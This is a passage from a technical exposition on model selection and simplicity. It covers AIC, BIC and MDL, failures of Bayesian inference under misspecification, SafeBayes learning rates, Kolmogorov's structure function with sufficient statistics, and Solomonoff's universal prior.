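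BIC approximates the average likelihood over all the values the parameters could have had, which is the quantity behind the "Occam factor" in the Mercury example. The data confine each parameter to a range that shrinks as 1/√n, so the penalty grows with n. MDL arrives at the same leading term by counting the bits needed to state each parameter, but its remaining term depends on how flexible the family is, so it can penalize two families with the same number of parameters differently, which BIC can't do. An MDL code can be built by averaging over parameter values, by predicting each observation from those before it, or by dividing the best likelihood for the actual data by the sum of the best likelihoods for all possible data. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) shows that all three reach the same optimum except for terms that vanish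 as the data grow.

AIC and BIC can favor different models over a wide range of sample sizes. Suppose exceptions occur at random at 4.5% of the odd places in the alternating string and 5.5% of the even ones. Using the two true rates instead of the overall 5% saves only 0.00038 bits per observation. On average, AIC starts to favor the two-rate model at about 1,900 observations, and BIC at about 16,500. Between these sizes, AIC typically picks the model that predicts new data better, because 1,900 is also where the saving starts to outweigh the harm from estimating a second rate.

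If the two rates are equal, AIC still selects the two-rate model in about 16% of samples, even with millions of observations. BIC does so in only 0.9% of samples of 1,000 and 0.02% of samples of a million. So BIC is better for someone who wants to know whether the rates differ and thinks they may be exactly equal, while AIC is better for someone who only wants good predictions and expects every model on the list to be a simplification. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that, for regression problems, no method can fully combine the advantages of both.

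The two-rate model's early losses also explain BIC's slowness. With little data, the model's estimates are poor, so it predicts worse than the simpler model. Later it predicts better, but its total still includes the early losses, so a statistician who compares totals keeps choosing the simpler model for a long time. Grünwald describes such a delay in a 2007 blog post, *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*. In some cases Bayesian inference needs more data than leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a statistician predicts each observation from all the others. With Steven de Rooij and Tim van Erven, he developed a code that can switch between models partway through the data and converges faster than Bayes in those cases.

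### Does simplicity only help with prediction?

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober pointed out that statisticians had built simplicity into a mechanical rule. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton calls this "quite a revelation", because philosophers had treated simplicity as an obscure metaphysical virtue that took deep insight to recognize.

Forster and Sober's argument is about families of curves. Suppose a scientist has 20 noisy measurements and compares the family of straight lines with the family of parabolas. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term has coefficient 0, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line. For the same reason, "the truth is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the truth is a parabola, possibly a straight one". Neither likelihood nor probability seems to give the scientist a reason to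 use the line.

Forster and Sober therefore ask how well each family predicts. A scientist fits the family's best curve to one set of data and then uses it to predict another set from the same source. The family's predictive accuracy is its average success over many repetitions. More flexible families follow the noise in the first set more closely, and that noise doesn't recur in the second. Akaike's theorem gives the size of this effect, so a scientist can estimate predictive accuracy from the fit and the number of parameters. The scientist can therefore treat the number of parameters as evidence of how well a family will predict, without assuming that nature is simple.

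Akaike's estimate is unbiased for a family of models that the scientist specified without looking at the data, just as code lengths are meaningful only for a code fixed in advance. If the scientist fits a parabola to the data and then declares the best-fitting curve a family of its own, with no adjustable parameters, Akaike's correction is zero only because the scientist has hidden the adjustment.

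The most important of Mayo-Wilson and Kelly's three complaints about arguments of this kind is that simple theories can improve prediction even when everybody knows that the truth is complex. The 500-bit rule is an example. Someone who knows that such a rule exists, but not which one it is, will still predict best with "alternates, with 5% errors" until there is enough data to identify the rule. That person has a reason to use the noisy model but not to believe it. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly conclude that the argument leads to an anti-realist view of science, in which theories are instruments for prediction. It doesn't give realists the reason they want for thinking that simple theories are true, but that is no objection for somebody who only has to forecast the next 1,000 bits.

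They also object that the argument depends on random data, although the razor seems just as compelling when the data are discrete and deterministic. The objection holds for Akaike's theorem. If 20 measurements lie exactly on a straight line, the best-fitting parabola is that same line, so both families make identical predictions and there is no overfitting to correct. Most people would still call the line simpler. Description length does apply to such data, because a line takes fewer coefficients to state than a parabola. The counting argument about accidental matches also applies, because it needs randomness only in how the learner samples the positions, not in the string itself.

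A remaining objection is that good predictions may fail once somebody intervenes. The number of ashtrays in a region may predict its cancer rate accurately, but banning ashtrays would not reduce cancer by the amount the equation implies. Data collected under the ban come from a different process than the old data, so Akaike's theorem doesn't cover them. A simple model that is approximately correct for one process may be badly wrong for another, and we can't tell this from its length or its fit to the old data.

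### When every available model is wrong

The methods so far work best when the list contains the truth or comes arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise one would hope that they at least find the best model on the list. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that standard forms of Bayesian inference and MDL can fail to do so, however much data arrives. ("Misspecification" is the statisticians' term for a list of models that doesn't contain the truth.)

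Grünwald and Langford's learner starts with classifiers, which are deterministic rules that label each instance 0 or 1. A classifier used as a deterministic model has likelihood 0 after its first mistake, so the learner turns it into a probabilistic model by adding an error rate θ. Under this model, the label agrees with the classifier with probability 1 − θ for every instance. The same step turns "strictly alternates" into "alternates, with 5% errors". Using a constant error rate assumes that nothing else about the instance helps predict when the classifier is wrong, which is false in their example.

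In one version of the example, 70% of instances are hard and 30% are easy. Each label is a fair coin flip. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time on both kinds of instance. There are also infinitely many bad classifiers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They get every easy instance right but guess independently on the hard ones, so each is wrong 35% of the time.

Suppose the learner sees 10,000 examples and looks for the shortest two-part description. The good classifier takes very few bits to name, but because its error rate is 20%, the labels take 0.722 bits each, or about 7,200 bits in total. A bad classifier gets all 7,000 or so hard examples right with probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, so there is probably one that does among roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰. Stating its number takes about 7,000 bits, plus about 25 with a suitable code. The labels then take no bits, because this classifier has made no mistakes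 on the examples. The learner therefore picks it, even though it will be wrong on 35% of new instances.

More data doesn't help, because both totals grow in proportion to it and the lucky classifier's total remains smaller. Each time the current best classifier stops matching the labels, one with a longer number replaces it. The 7,000-bit number is in effect a copy of the 7,000 hard labels, so it is as useless for prediction as the exact list of the alternating string.

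Copying all the labels would take 10,000 bits, more than the good classifier needs. Copying only the hard labels takes fewer bits because the bad classifiers already supply the easy ones. A model that followed the bad classifiers on easy instances, where they all agree, and the good classifier on hard ones would need only about 5,050 bits. But the learner can't consider it, since every model on the list relies on a single classifier with a single error rate. The learner can only choose between the good classifier, whose model doesn't use the bad classifiers' information about the easy labels, and a bad classifier that has in effect memorized the hard labels.

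The gap is largest when the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, in which case MDL's choice can be wrong up to 36% of the time. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, MDL's choice can be wrong up to 4% of the time. A Bayesian who averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, can also do worse than the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove, with a modified example, that this Bayesian's error rate can stay near 26% when 20% is possible, and they suspect that the true limit is as high as for MDL. They also prove an upper limit on the Bayesian's error rate. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the Bayesian's total log loss, which in the long run can't exceed the best classifier's by more than a negligible amount per label. So if the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the Bayesian's long-run average error rate is at most about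 8%.

The failure can occur even when the prior favors the good classifier, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. *Safe learning* (Grünwald, 2010), a later summary, gives that classifier half of the prior and places its model within a small divergence of the truth. But the prior must leave enough weight for classifiers far down the list. If the weights fall roughly as 1/k, encoding the kth classifier takes about log₂ k bits. If they fall as 1/k², it takes twice as many bits, and the lucky classifier in the example would lose. Even then, MDL can end up with an error rate of 2% when 1% is possible.

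Some people told Grünwald and Langford that the example was unnatural. The two agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but think that related problems may well occur. To check whether their way of turning classifiers into probabilistic models was unusual, they described the classifiers to three Bayesians and asked how they would proceed. All three chose the method Grünwald and Langford had used. The failure requires a very rich list of models. If the classifiers have finite VC dimension, a Bayesian learner will find the best one in the long run, although with a large finite list the same problem can occur when there are few examples.

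Adding models to the list can also remove the problem. The learner could include every possible way in which errors might depend on the instance, so that the truth is on the list, but would then probably need far more data. Adding all mixtures of the existing models also restores convergence, but the learner may converge to a mixture that predicts labels less accurately. Grünwald and Langford give an example with three classifiers. For each instance, one of them, chosen at random, is right. The other two agree with each other, and a coin toss decides whether they are right. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time, and the best model built from one of them needs 0.92 bits per label. An equal mixture of the three has a smaller divergence from the truth and needs only 0.79 bits, but anyone who predicts the label it favours will follow the two that agree and be wrong half of the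 time.

The Occam bound gives a method that does find the best classifier. The learner adds to each classifier's observed error rate the margin

√( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / (2m) ),

where P(c) is the prior of classifier c and m is the number of examples, and picks the classifier with the smallest sum. For the good classifier, with a prior of one half and 10,000 examples, the sum is about 0.22. The lucky classifier has no observed errors, but its margin alone is about 0.49. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method approaches the lowest possible error rate for every distribution and every prior that excludes no classifier. It succeeds because it compares error rates directly, using a bound that assumes nothing about how the errors depend on the instance.

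### Giving the data less weight

For learners who want to keep Bayes' rule, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, propose to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate. The posterior is then proportional to

P(H) · P(x | H)^η.

At η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In terms of description length, the learner minimizes L(H) + η · (−log₂ P(x | H)), so a bit of data counts for less than a bit of model. Grünwald's earlier argument that the two should count equally assumed that one of the candidates was true. In the example with hard and easy instances, η = 1/2 halves the good classifier's 7,200 bits to 3,600, while the lucky classifier still needs 7,000. (Bad classifiers that are only partly lucky do better than that, but none gets below about 4,400.)

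A coin example shows why a smaller η helps. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner considers only the models "80% heads" and "20% heads". The first is closer to the truth. Each head adds two bits to its lead, and each tail takes two away. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, the 20% model would have only a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of ever getting ten bits ahead, so a prior penalty of ten bits would match the risk. With the 60% coin, that chance is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. The learner is treating each toss as stronger evidence than it is. With two models, this only delays the right choice, but with infinitely many bad models, there may always be one far enough ahead to overcome its prior penalty.

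Setting η to 0.29 corrects the mismatch exactly. Each toss then counts for 0.585 bits, and the wrong model has to be about 17 tosses ahead to gain ten bits, which happens with probability (2/3)^17.1, or 2⁻¹⁰ again. In general, let q* be the model on the list with the smallest divergence from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen require that the true average of

( q(x) / q*(x) )^η

is at most 1 for every other model q. For the coin, this holds for every η up to 0.29. When the condition holds, the modified rule is mathematically equivalent to the ordinary Bayes' rule applied to a different list of models, one that does contain the truth, so the usual convergence theorems apply. The price of a small η is that the learner needs more data, roughly in proportion to 1/η.

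Some wrong lists don't need this treatment. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, "80% heads" is still the better model, and no mixture of the two models is closer to the truth. In this case, η = 1 satisfies the condition. Grünwald and van Ommen call such misspecification benign. Misspecification is bad if some mixture is closer to the truth than any single model. For the 60% coin, a mixture with two thirds of the weight on "80% heads" gives exactly the right probability.

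The problem arises in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. In the simplest experiment, a fair coin flip determines what kind of data point the learner gets. After heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is 0 plus noise. After tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The best prediction is always y = 0. The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, which is false because the points at (0, 0) have none. With 100 data points, Bayesian averaging produces a wiggly curve that predicts badly. Leaving out the points at (0, 0) makes the predictions very good, even though those points lie exactly on the correct curve.

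The posterior mixture in such experiments can compress the data better than any single model on the list, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The high-degree polynomials in the mixture are all bad models, but they predict nearly the same value at x = 0, where half of the data lie, so the mixture is very precise there. In a related experiment with up to 50 explanatory variables, only four of which mattered, the mixture's log-likelihood was about 30 units higher than the best single model's after about 90 observations. If the model and prior had been correct, the probability of such a lead would have been below e⁻³⁰. A statistician who sees such a lead can therefore conclude that something is wrong with the model or prior.

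A suitable η depends on the unknown truth. The obvious Bayesian choice, the η under which the mixture predicts the data best, favours values near 1 because the mixture benefits from hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, measures how well a single model drawn at random from the current posterior would predict each successive observation on average, then picks the η with the best total. A posterior made up of bad models scores poorly, even if their mixture predicts well. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4.

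When the model was wrong, SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference and usually found the four relevant variables. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse. With the wrong model, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed much more data when the learner could use 100 variables instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many, but stress that they have not proved this. They describe their main experiment as "evilly chosen", but a smaller version of the problem remained when they gave the easy points a little noise and moved them elsewhere. They also cite work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several real data sets. In 2020 de Heide, Grünwald and two colleagues proved for a broad class of regression models that the posterior with a small enough η concentrates around the best available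 approximation if extreme observations are rare enough.

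## Separating structure from noise in a single body of data

For the alternating string, "alternates, with a list of 50 exceptions" takes 292 bits in total, and "alternates, with 5% errors" takes 291. The totals are almost equal, even though the first model treats the exceptions as structure and the second treats them as noise. A second string from the same source would show whether the exceptions fall in the same places again. Often, though, there is only one body of data, and then it isn't obvious whether the data determine where structure ends and noise begins.

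In talks in Tallinn in 1973 and Moscow in 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to find the boundary between structure and noise. He published only an abstract of a few lines about it. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs the idea from that abstract, his students' work and the recollections of people who heard him.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In this approach, a model of the data x is a finite set S of strings that contains x. Every member of the set has the same probability, 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of members. To state the data with the model's help, one gives the serial number of x within S, which takes log₂|S| bits. The fair coin becomes the set of all strings of 1,000 bits. "Alternates, with 5% errors" becomes the set of all strings that depart from the alternation at exactly 50 places. (Allowing unequal probabilities changes the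 results only by terms of the order of log n, where n is the length of the data.)

Let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts. The structure function of x is

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

For each complexity limit α, the Kolmogorov structure function gives the log-size of the smallest set that contains the data and can be described in at most α bits.

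Suppose the 50 exceptions in the alternating string have no pattern, and ignore the few bits needed to state the string's length and the alternation. The simplest set contains all 1,000-bit strings and has a log-size of 1,000. Stating the alternation and the number of exceptions adds about 10 bits to the description and narrows the set to 2²⁸² strings, which lowers the curve by 718.

From here on, each further bit of description only halves the set. One can list the exceptions from left to right, starting with "the first is at place 17". Each takes 5.6 bits on average and reduces the log-size by the same amount, so the curve falls with a slope of −1 until the model contains the whole string. If the exceptions are evenly spread, the curve passes through these points:

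| Set that contains the string | Bits for the set | Log-size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alternating, with 50 exceptions anywhere | 10 | 282 | 292 |
| The same, with the first 20 exceptions listed | 124 | 168 | 292 |
| The same, with the first 40 exceptions listed | 238 | 54 | 292 |
| The string alone | 292 | 0 | 292 |

The total can't be smaller than K(x), apart from a small constant, because the set and the serial number together are a description of x. If the exceptions have no pattern, K(x) is about 292 bits, so no set gives a smaller total than those in the last four rows. The bend in the curve, at the second row, is the natural place for the boundary.

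### Typical strings and sufficient statistics

In *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2015) compare two 100-bit strings, one from a table of random numbers and one all zeros. A fair coin produces each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Yet most people would accept the coin as an explanation of the first string and reject it for the second, and the probabilities do not explain why.

Kolmogorov complexity does. The randomness deficiency of x in S is

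δ(x | S) = log₂|S| − K(x | S),

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives a list of the members of S as input. For most members, this length is close to log₂|S|, since there are too few short programs to go round. A deficiency near zero therefore means that x is a typical member of the set. The string of zeros has a deficiency of nearly 100 in the set of all 100-bit strings. The alternating string has a deficiency of about 708 in the set of all 1,000-bit strings and about zero in the set of alternating strings with 50 exceptions.

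A typical member of a set has all the simple properties that nearly all members share. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with a picture of rain. If the channel has too little capacity for the whole picture, the sender can transmit only that it shows rain and let the receiver draw the drops at random.

They also consider 100,000 flips of a fair coin that all happen to come up 0. A method that named the fair coin as the source would be right, but they would still call it bad. They aim to find a model for which the data are typical, whether or not that model is the true source.

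Typicality is not enough, because every string is typical of the set that contains only itself. The other requirement is a short description. A set S is a sufficient statistic for x if its two-part code is as short as the shortest program for x, apart from a small constant:

K(S) + log₂|S| ≈ K(x).

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the term "sufficient" for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample. For example, the mean of the measurements is sufficient for estimating the centre of a bell curve of known width. The separate means of the even-numbered and odd-numbered measurements are together also sufficient, but they include irrelevant detail.

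Every row of the table except the first is a sufficient statistic. These four rows have the same total length because each bit added to the model removes one bit from the serial number. Applying the razor by choosing the shortest total excludes the first row, the set of all strings, but doesn't decide among the other four. That requires applying the razor a second time. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi explicitly appeal to Ockham when they choose the least complex sufficient statistic, called the minimal sufficient statistic. In the table it is the second row, with about 10 bits of structure and 282 bits of noise.

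The reason for this second choice is that the longer models include accidents of one particular string, such as an exception at place 17, which don't help with any other data. Total length gives no reason for the choice. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, remark that "a good map of Montreal is not Montreal itself".

In 1988 Moshe Koppel named a closely related quantity "sophistication". It is the length of the part of a shortest description that specifies the structure, and he described it as the least planning that must have gone into the string. Sophistication is low for a string of zeros, which is simple, and also for a record of coin flips, which has high complexity but almost no structure. This answers Semenov and colleagues' question about what good a fair-coin model is if it doesn't compress the data at all. The model is useful because it is simple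 and its two-part code is nearly as short as any description can be. Nobody can prove that the code is nearly the shortest for a given record, and somebody may yet discover a regularity in it.

The curve can also have several steep drops. Take 10,000 bits of the string from the previous section, where an exact rule of 500 bits determines the exceptions and 30 bits describe which half of the places can have them. Among the obvious sets, the log-size falls from 10,000 to about 2,860 once the model states the alternation. Adding the 30 bits lowers it to about 2,340, and including the exact rule lowers it to zero. Bédard and Bergeron interpret such drops as levels of structure and propose them as a definition of emergence, partly inspired by Daniel Dennett's view that useful patterns are real.

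### The shortest code within a complexity limit

People can often consider only fairly simple models, none of which may be a sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem covers this case. For every limit α, the set with the shortest two-part code among those of complexity at most α also has nearly the smallest randomness deficiency that any of them can have. They call such a set the best-fitting model, so "fit" here means typicality. The smallest deficiency is

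h_x(α) + α − K(x),

up to terms of the order of log n.

The theorem rests on an equation for the excess of a two-part code over the shortest program. Apart from a constant,

K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x) = δ(x | S) + K(S | x*),

where x* is the shortest program for x. The first term on the right measures how untypical the data are. The second is the amount of information in the model that has nothing to do with the data. Suppose x is a patternless string of n bits, and S contains all n-bit strings plus one unrelated patternless string of n/2 bits. Then x is typical of S, but describing the extra string wastes about n/2 bits. Vereshchagin and Shen report that one can always replace such a set with one of the same size that lacks the irrelevant information, apart from logarithmic terms. So in the shortest code within a limit, any excess that remains comes from the data being untypical.

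The theorem holds for every string with certainty, not just with high probability, and it doesn't assume that the true source is among the models. It is consistent with Grünwald and Langford's example, in which the shortest code led to a bad classifier, because their learner had to rely on a single classifier, whereas Vereshchagin and Vitányi allow every set with a short enough description, including one that combines several classifiers. The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about new data, since typicality concerns only the string at hand.

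The code for the data x must be its full serial number in the set S, which takes log₂|S| bits, even if x has a shorter description. Otherwise a fair coin would model a string of zeros as well as "always 0" does, because both models are short and a short program could print the zeros under either.

### Limits of computation and precision

No program can compute the structure function. One can approximate it from above by running all programs of up to α bits in parallel, noting every set they list that contains x, and keeping the one with the shortest total. The search eventually finds the best set, but nobody can tell when, because a program still running might list a better one. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic from x and K(x), even approximately.

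Stopping early is risky because a shorter code does not always mean a better model. A worse set with an efficient program can have a shorter total code than a good set whose program is longer than necessary. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, compare the search for short codes to a jigsaw puzzle, where sorting the pieces by colour helps but sorting them by shape creates order without bringing the solution closer. They show that the models may alternate between good and bad on the way to the optimum, although a large enough reduction in total code length guarantees an improvement.

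Another difficulty is that the theorems allow an error of some unspecified multiple of log₂ n, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 bits of data. The whole model in the second row of the table is also roughly 10 bits, so at this length the theorems can't even guarantee that its complexity differs from that of the set of all strings. Gács and colleagues warn that such logarithmic terms may dominate everything else precisely when the data are regular, and they derive sharper results for this reason.

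### Strings without a simple model

Kolmogorov called a string (α, β)-stochastic if some set of complexity at most α contains it with a deficiency of at most β. The alternating string meets this condition with small α and β. A string that meets it only when α or β is large is non-stochastic, meaning no simple set has it as a typical member.

Such strings exist. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the structure function can have essentially any shape, as long as it starts no higher than n, falls by at least one for each bit of description and reaches zero at K(x). Some million-bit strings, for example, have a complexity of about 999,000 and a deficiency of about 1,000 in every set much simpler than themselves. They look almost like coin flips, but neither the fair coin nor any other model much shorter than the string itself is adequate. In his abstract, Kolmogorov calls a string random only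 in a "negative" sense if it merely lacks a short description. To be random in the positive sense, it must also be typical of a simple set.

Probably no one will ever observe a non-stochastic string. The proofs don't provide a natural example, and Vereshchagin and Shen show that simple random processes almost never produce one. If a process takes k bits to describe, the probability that its output needs a model of more than k + d bits is at most 2⁻ᵈ, apart from logarithmic terms. Leonid Levin worked out the possible shapes of the curve when Kolmogorov asked him about them, but he never published the result because he didn't believe such strings could exist in the world.

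### The flatness objection

Levin's doubt came from a connection with the halting problem. Imagine an infinite list that shows, for every program, whether it ever stops. The information that the list contains about x is the number of bits by which the shortest description of x would shrink if one could consult it. Gács and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient statistic is at most about as complex as this amount, so every non-stochastic string shares a lot of information with the list. (The converse is false. Of all the programs of up to n bits that halt, the one that runs longest contains about n bits of such information, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that it is typical of a very simple set.)

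Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, uses this connection to object to the whole approach. He relies on Levin's Independence Postulate, which says that data one can locate in the physical world with short instructions share almost no information with any sequence that has a short mathematical definition, such as the halting list. If the postulate is true, the minimal sufficient statistics of physical data are all very simple. The curve of the best total within a limit of α bits, h_x(α) + α, then drops to K(x) almost at once and stays flat, so it has the same form for all physical data.

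The alternating string shows how this happens. Its shortest program has about 292 bits and surely finishes within a billion steps. One can describe the set of all strings that programs of up to 292 bits print within a billion steps by stating just those two numbers. This takes only a few bits, and the set's log-size is about 292 bits, so its total is also about 292. By the theory's standards, the set is therefore as good a model as "alternating, with 50 exceptions anywhere". But alternation isn't part of its description, and the set also contains many strings with entirely different patterns.

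The same trick removes the extra drops in the 10,000-bit example. The set of all strings that programs of about 500 bits print quickly takes perhaps a few dozen bits to describe, and its total is little more than 500 bits. The levels of structure therefore disappear, and the 500-bit rule becomes noise. Nearly all of the shortest description of a novel would also become noise if a program could reconstruct the text from it in a reasonable time. The trick fails only if every short program for a string runs for longer than any number of steps that has a short description. Epstein concludes that the structure function really identifies strings of this kind.

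Vereshchagin and Shen had already found a related problem. They show that the best models can always be taken from a standard family, and that the information in these models is the same for all data. It amounts to the number of strings up to a certain complexity. Finding a good model therefore seems to reveal nothing specific about the data, and they say it is unclear how to resolve this. They discuss accepting only sets that can be computed from the data by a short program that halts on every input, but some strings have only trivial models of this kind. Bauwens (2009), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models ...*, proves that the minimal sufficient statistics of some strings can contain substantial information that is not about halting.

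The Independence Postulate is not a theorem, and Epstein himself thinks it conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If measuring a million electrons produces a world for every possible record, one of those records contains a great deal of information about which programs halt. But the objection barely depends on the postulate, because Vereshchagin and Shen's probability bound implies that the curve will almost certainly be flat for any data from a simple random process.

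### Restricting the models

Epstein concludes that separating structure from noise requires strict limits on the models and their encoding, as in practical uses of MDL. If only Markov chains are allowed, for instance, the set of everything that quick programs print is excluded. A restricted class can also fail, which Epstein counts in its favour. A short program can print the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on without gaps, but all blocks of a given length are equally frequent in the long run, so a Markov chain with few parameters can hardly compress the string. With unrestricted sets, no physical data could show such a failure, so Epstein calls the unrestricted theory unfalsifiable and compares it to a class of classifiers with infinite VC dimension.

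Vereshchagin and Shen also study restricted classes. Their main example is the Hamming ball, the set of all strings that differ from a given centre in at most r places. It suits messages that have passed through a noisy channel, with the original message as the centre and the maximum number of changed bits as r. The theorem about short codes and typicality also holds for this class. For the alternating string, the natural choice is a ball around the perfect alternation with r = 50. Describing this ball takes about 10 bits and its log-size is about 282, so the boundary between structure and noise is back where most people would put it.

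For other data, Hamming balls put the boundary between structure and noise in the wrong place. Repeating each of 100 coin flips ten times gives a string of 1,000 bits. If all sets are allowed, the set of strings in which every bit occurs ten times in a row takes only a few bits to describe and has a log-size of 100, so the repetition is structure and the flips are noise. But a Hamming ball can't express repetition. If its centre differs from the string in at most four places, a majority vote within each group of ten recovers the string, so the centre must be about as complex as the string. Balls with more distant centres are so large that a simpler centre doesn't offset their size. Only the ball that contains just the string has a description length and log-size that total about 100 bits, so this measure counts all 100 flips as structure. Vereshchagin and Shen make the same point in general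 for error-correcting codes, which repeat information so that a receiver can repair damaged messages.

Epstein is not sure that the restriction solves the problem. The known proofs that restricted curves can have any shape construct strings with a lot of information about the halting problem, and these are as unlikely to occur in nature as the strings in the unrestricted case. He allows that other strings may have the same curves, and the repeated coin flips are an ordinary example of data whose curve isn't flat.

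Anyone who restricts the models concedes that the data alone do not fix the boundary between structure and noise. They have to choose the class of models on other grounds, for example because they know that a message went through a noisy channel. Gács and colleagues similarly concede that the relevant information in a painting may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what one is interested in.

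## Deterministic and probabilistic hypotheses in Solomonoff induction

Someone who only wants to predict the next bit can average the predictions of every hypothesis that the data allow, giving shorter hypotheses more weight. They don't have to decide where structure ends and noise begins. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years later. Their prior, usually written M, can be built from deterministic programs alone or from a list of probabilistic models.

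### Two ways to build one prior

The first construction uses a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever taking a bit back. Instead of writing a program, somebody feeds the machine fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that the output then starts with the string x. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so

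M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, whether or not it goes on to print more. (A program counts only up to the bit at which x is complete, so that its continuations are not counted again.) Each program is a deterministic world. The coin flips stand for the predictor's ignorance of which world is the actual one.

The second construction starts from a list of probabilistic models ν and gives each a weight w(ν), for example 2^(−K(ν)):

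ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

The list of models in Solomonoff induction contains every model whose probabilities a program can calculate, including deterministic ones. No program can list all of these without also including some models whose probabilities can only be approximated from below. The probabilities in these additional models may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability belongs to programs that stop printing at some point.

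Rathmanner and Hutter use an example with two doors to show why a mixture of deterministic worlds can give probabilistic predictions. One door hides a cat and the other a dog, and you are 60% sure the cat is behind the first. The animals' places are fixed in each of the two possible worlds, but your prediction for the first door is the same as for a biased coin with a 60% chance of landing on "cat".

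Eight deterministic worlds, one for each string of three bits and each with weight 1/8, together give exactly the same predictions as the hypothesis of a fair coin tossed three times. If the first bit is 0, four worlds are left. Two of them continue with 0 and two with 1, so the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same happens after the second bit.

A universal machine contains such mixtures because each of its programs begins with the address of a machine to imitate, followed by the input for that machine. If a ten-bit address selects a machine that copies its input, then every string x of n bits has a program of n + 10 bits, consisting of the address followed by x. Each of these programs is a verbatim hypothesis, and together they form the fair-coin model with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, since random bits after the address are output unchanged. The contribution to M(x) is 2^(−n−10) whether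 we count the verbatim program for x or the fair-coin model. This is also why the copy of the alternating string and the fair coin needed the same 1,000 bits.

"Alternates, with 5% errors" is likewise a deterministic machine that uses its random input to decide where the errors go. Sorting all the programs by their addresses gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of address i) · λᵢ(x),

where λᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i prints x when its input is random. This is a weighted mixture of probabilistic models. Every model on the list appears in it, because each is the λᵢ of some machine.

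Researchers had long known that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that they define exactly the same family of priors. For every universal machine there are weights that make the mixture equal to M, and for every mixture whose weights a program can approach from below there is a universal machine whose M equals it. The only exception is the empty string, to which M always gives probability 1 and the mixture slightly less. The matching weights depend on the machine, so an arbitrary machine and an arbitrary set of weights need not give exactly the same prior.

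*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) concludes that someone who believes only in computable deterministic sequences behaves exactly like someone who also believes in a much larger set of random processes. The restriction to deterministic sequences is therefore less severe than it looks.

### What the mixture guarantees

Suppose the true process μ is on the list with weight 2^(−K(μ)). The sum that defines the mixture contains the term 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), and no other term is negative, so

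M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

for every string x. Encoding data with M therefore takes at most K(μ) bits more than encoding them with the true probabilities, however long the data become. So the Kullback-Leibler divergences of all the predictions, added up over the whole future, come to no more than K(μ) on average. A standard inequality says that the squared difference between two probabilities for the same bit is at most (ln 2)/2 times the divergence in bits. It follows that

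Σ E[ (M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where E is the average over the data that μ might produce, the sum runs over all times, and M's probabilities for 0 and 1 have been rescaled to add up to 1. Solomonoff published the result in 1978. Strictly, the bound includes a further constant that depends on the machine.

For a true process of 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 35. A prediction that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to this total, so an infinite future contains on average at most about 3,500 errors at least this large. For errors of at least one percentage point, the limit is about 350,000. The theorem does not determine when these errors will occur.

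If the true process is deterministic, a predictor who always names the more probable bit makes at most 100 mistakes. Each mistake means that M gave the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which cuts M(x) at least by half, and M(x) can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the contribution of the true program. Gilboa and Samuelson's agent might have to get through about 10³⁰ theories before reaching such a program, because each of its mistakes is sure to rule out only one theory, while a mistake by the mixture M rules out at least half of the remaining weight.

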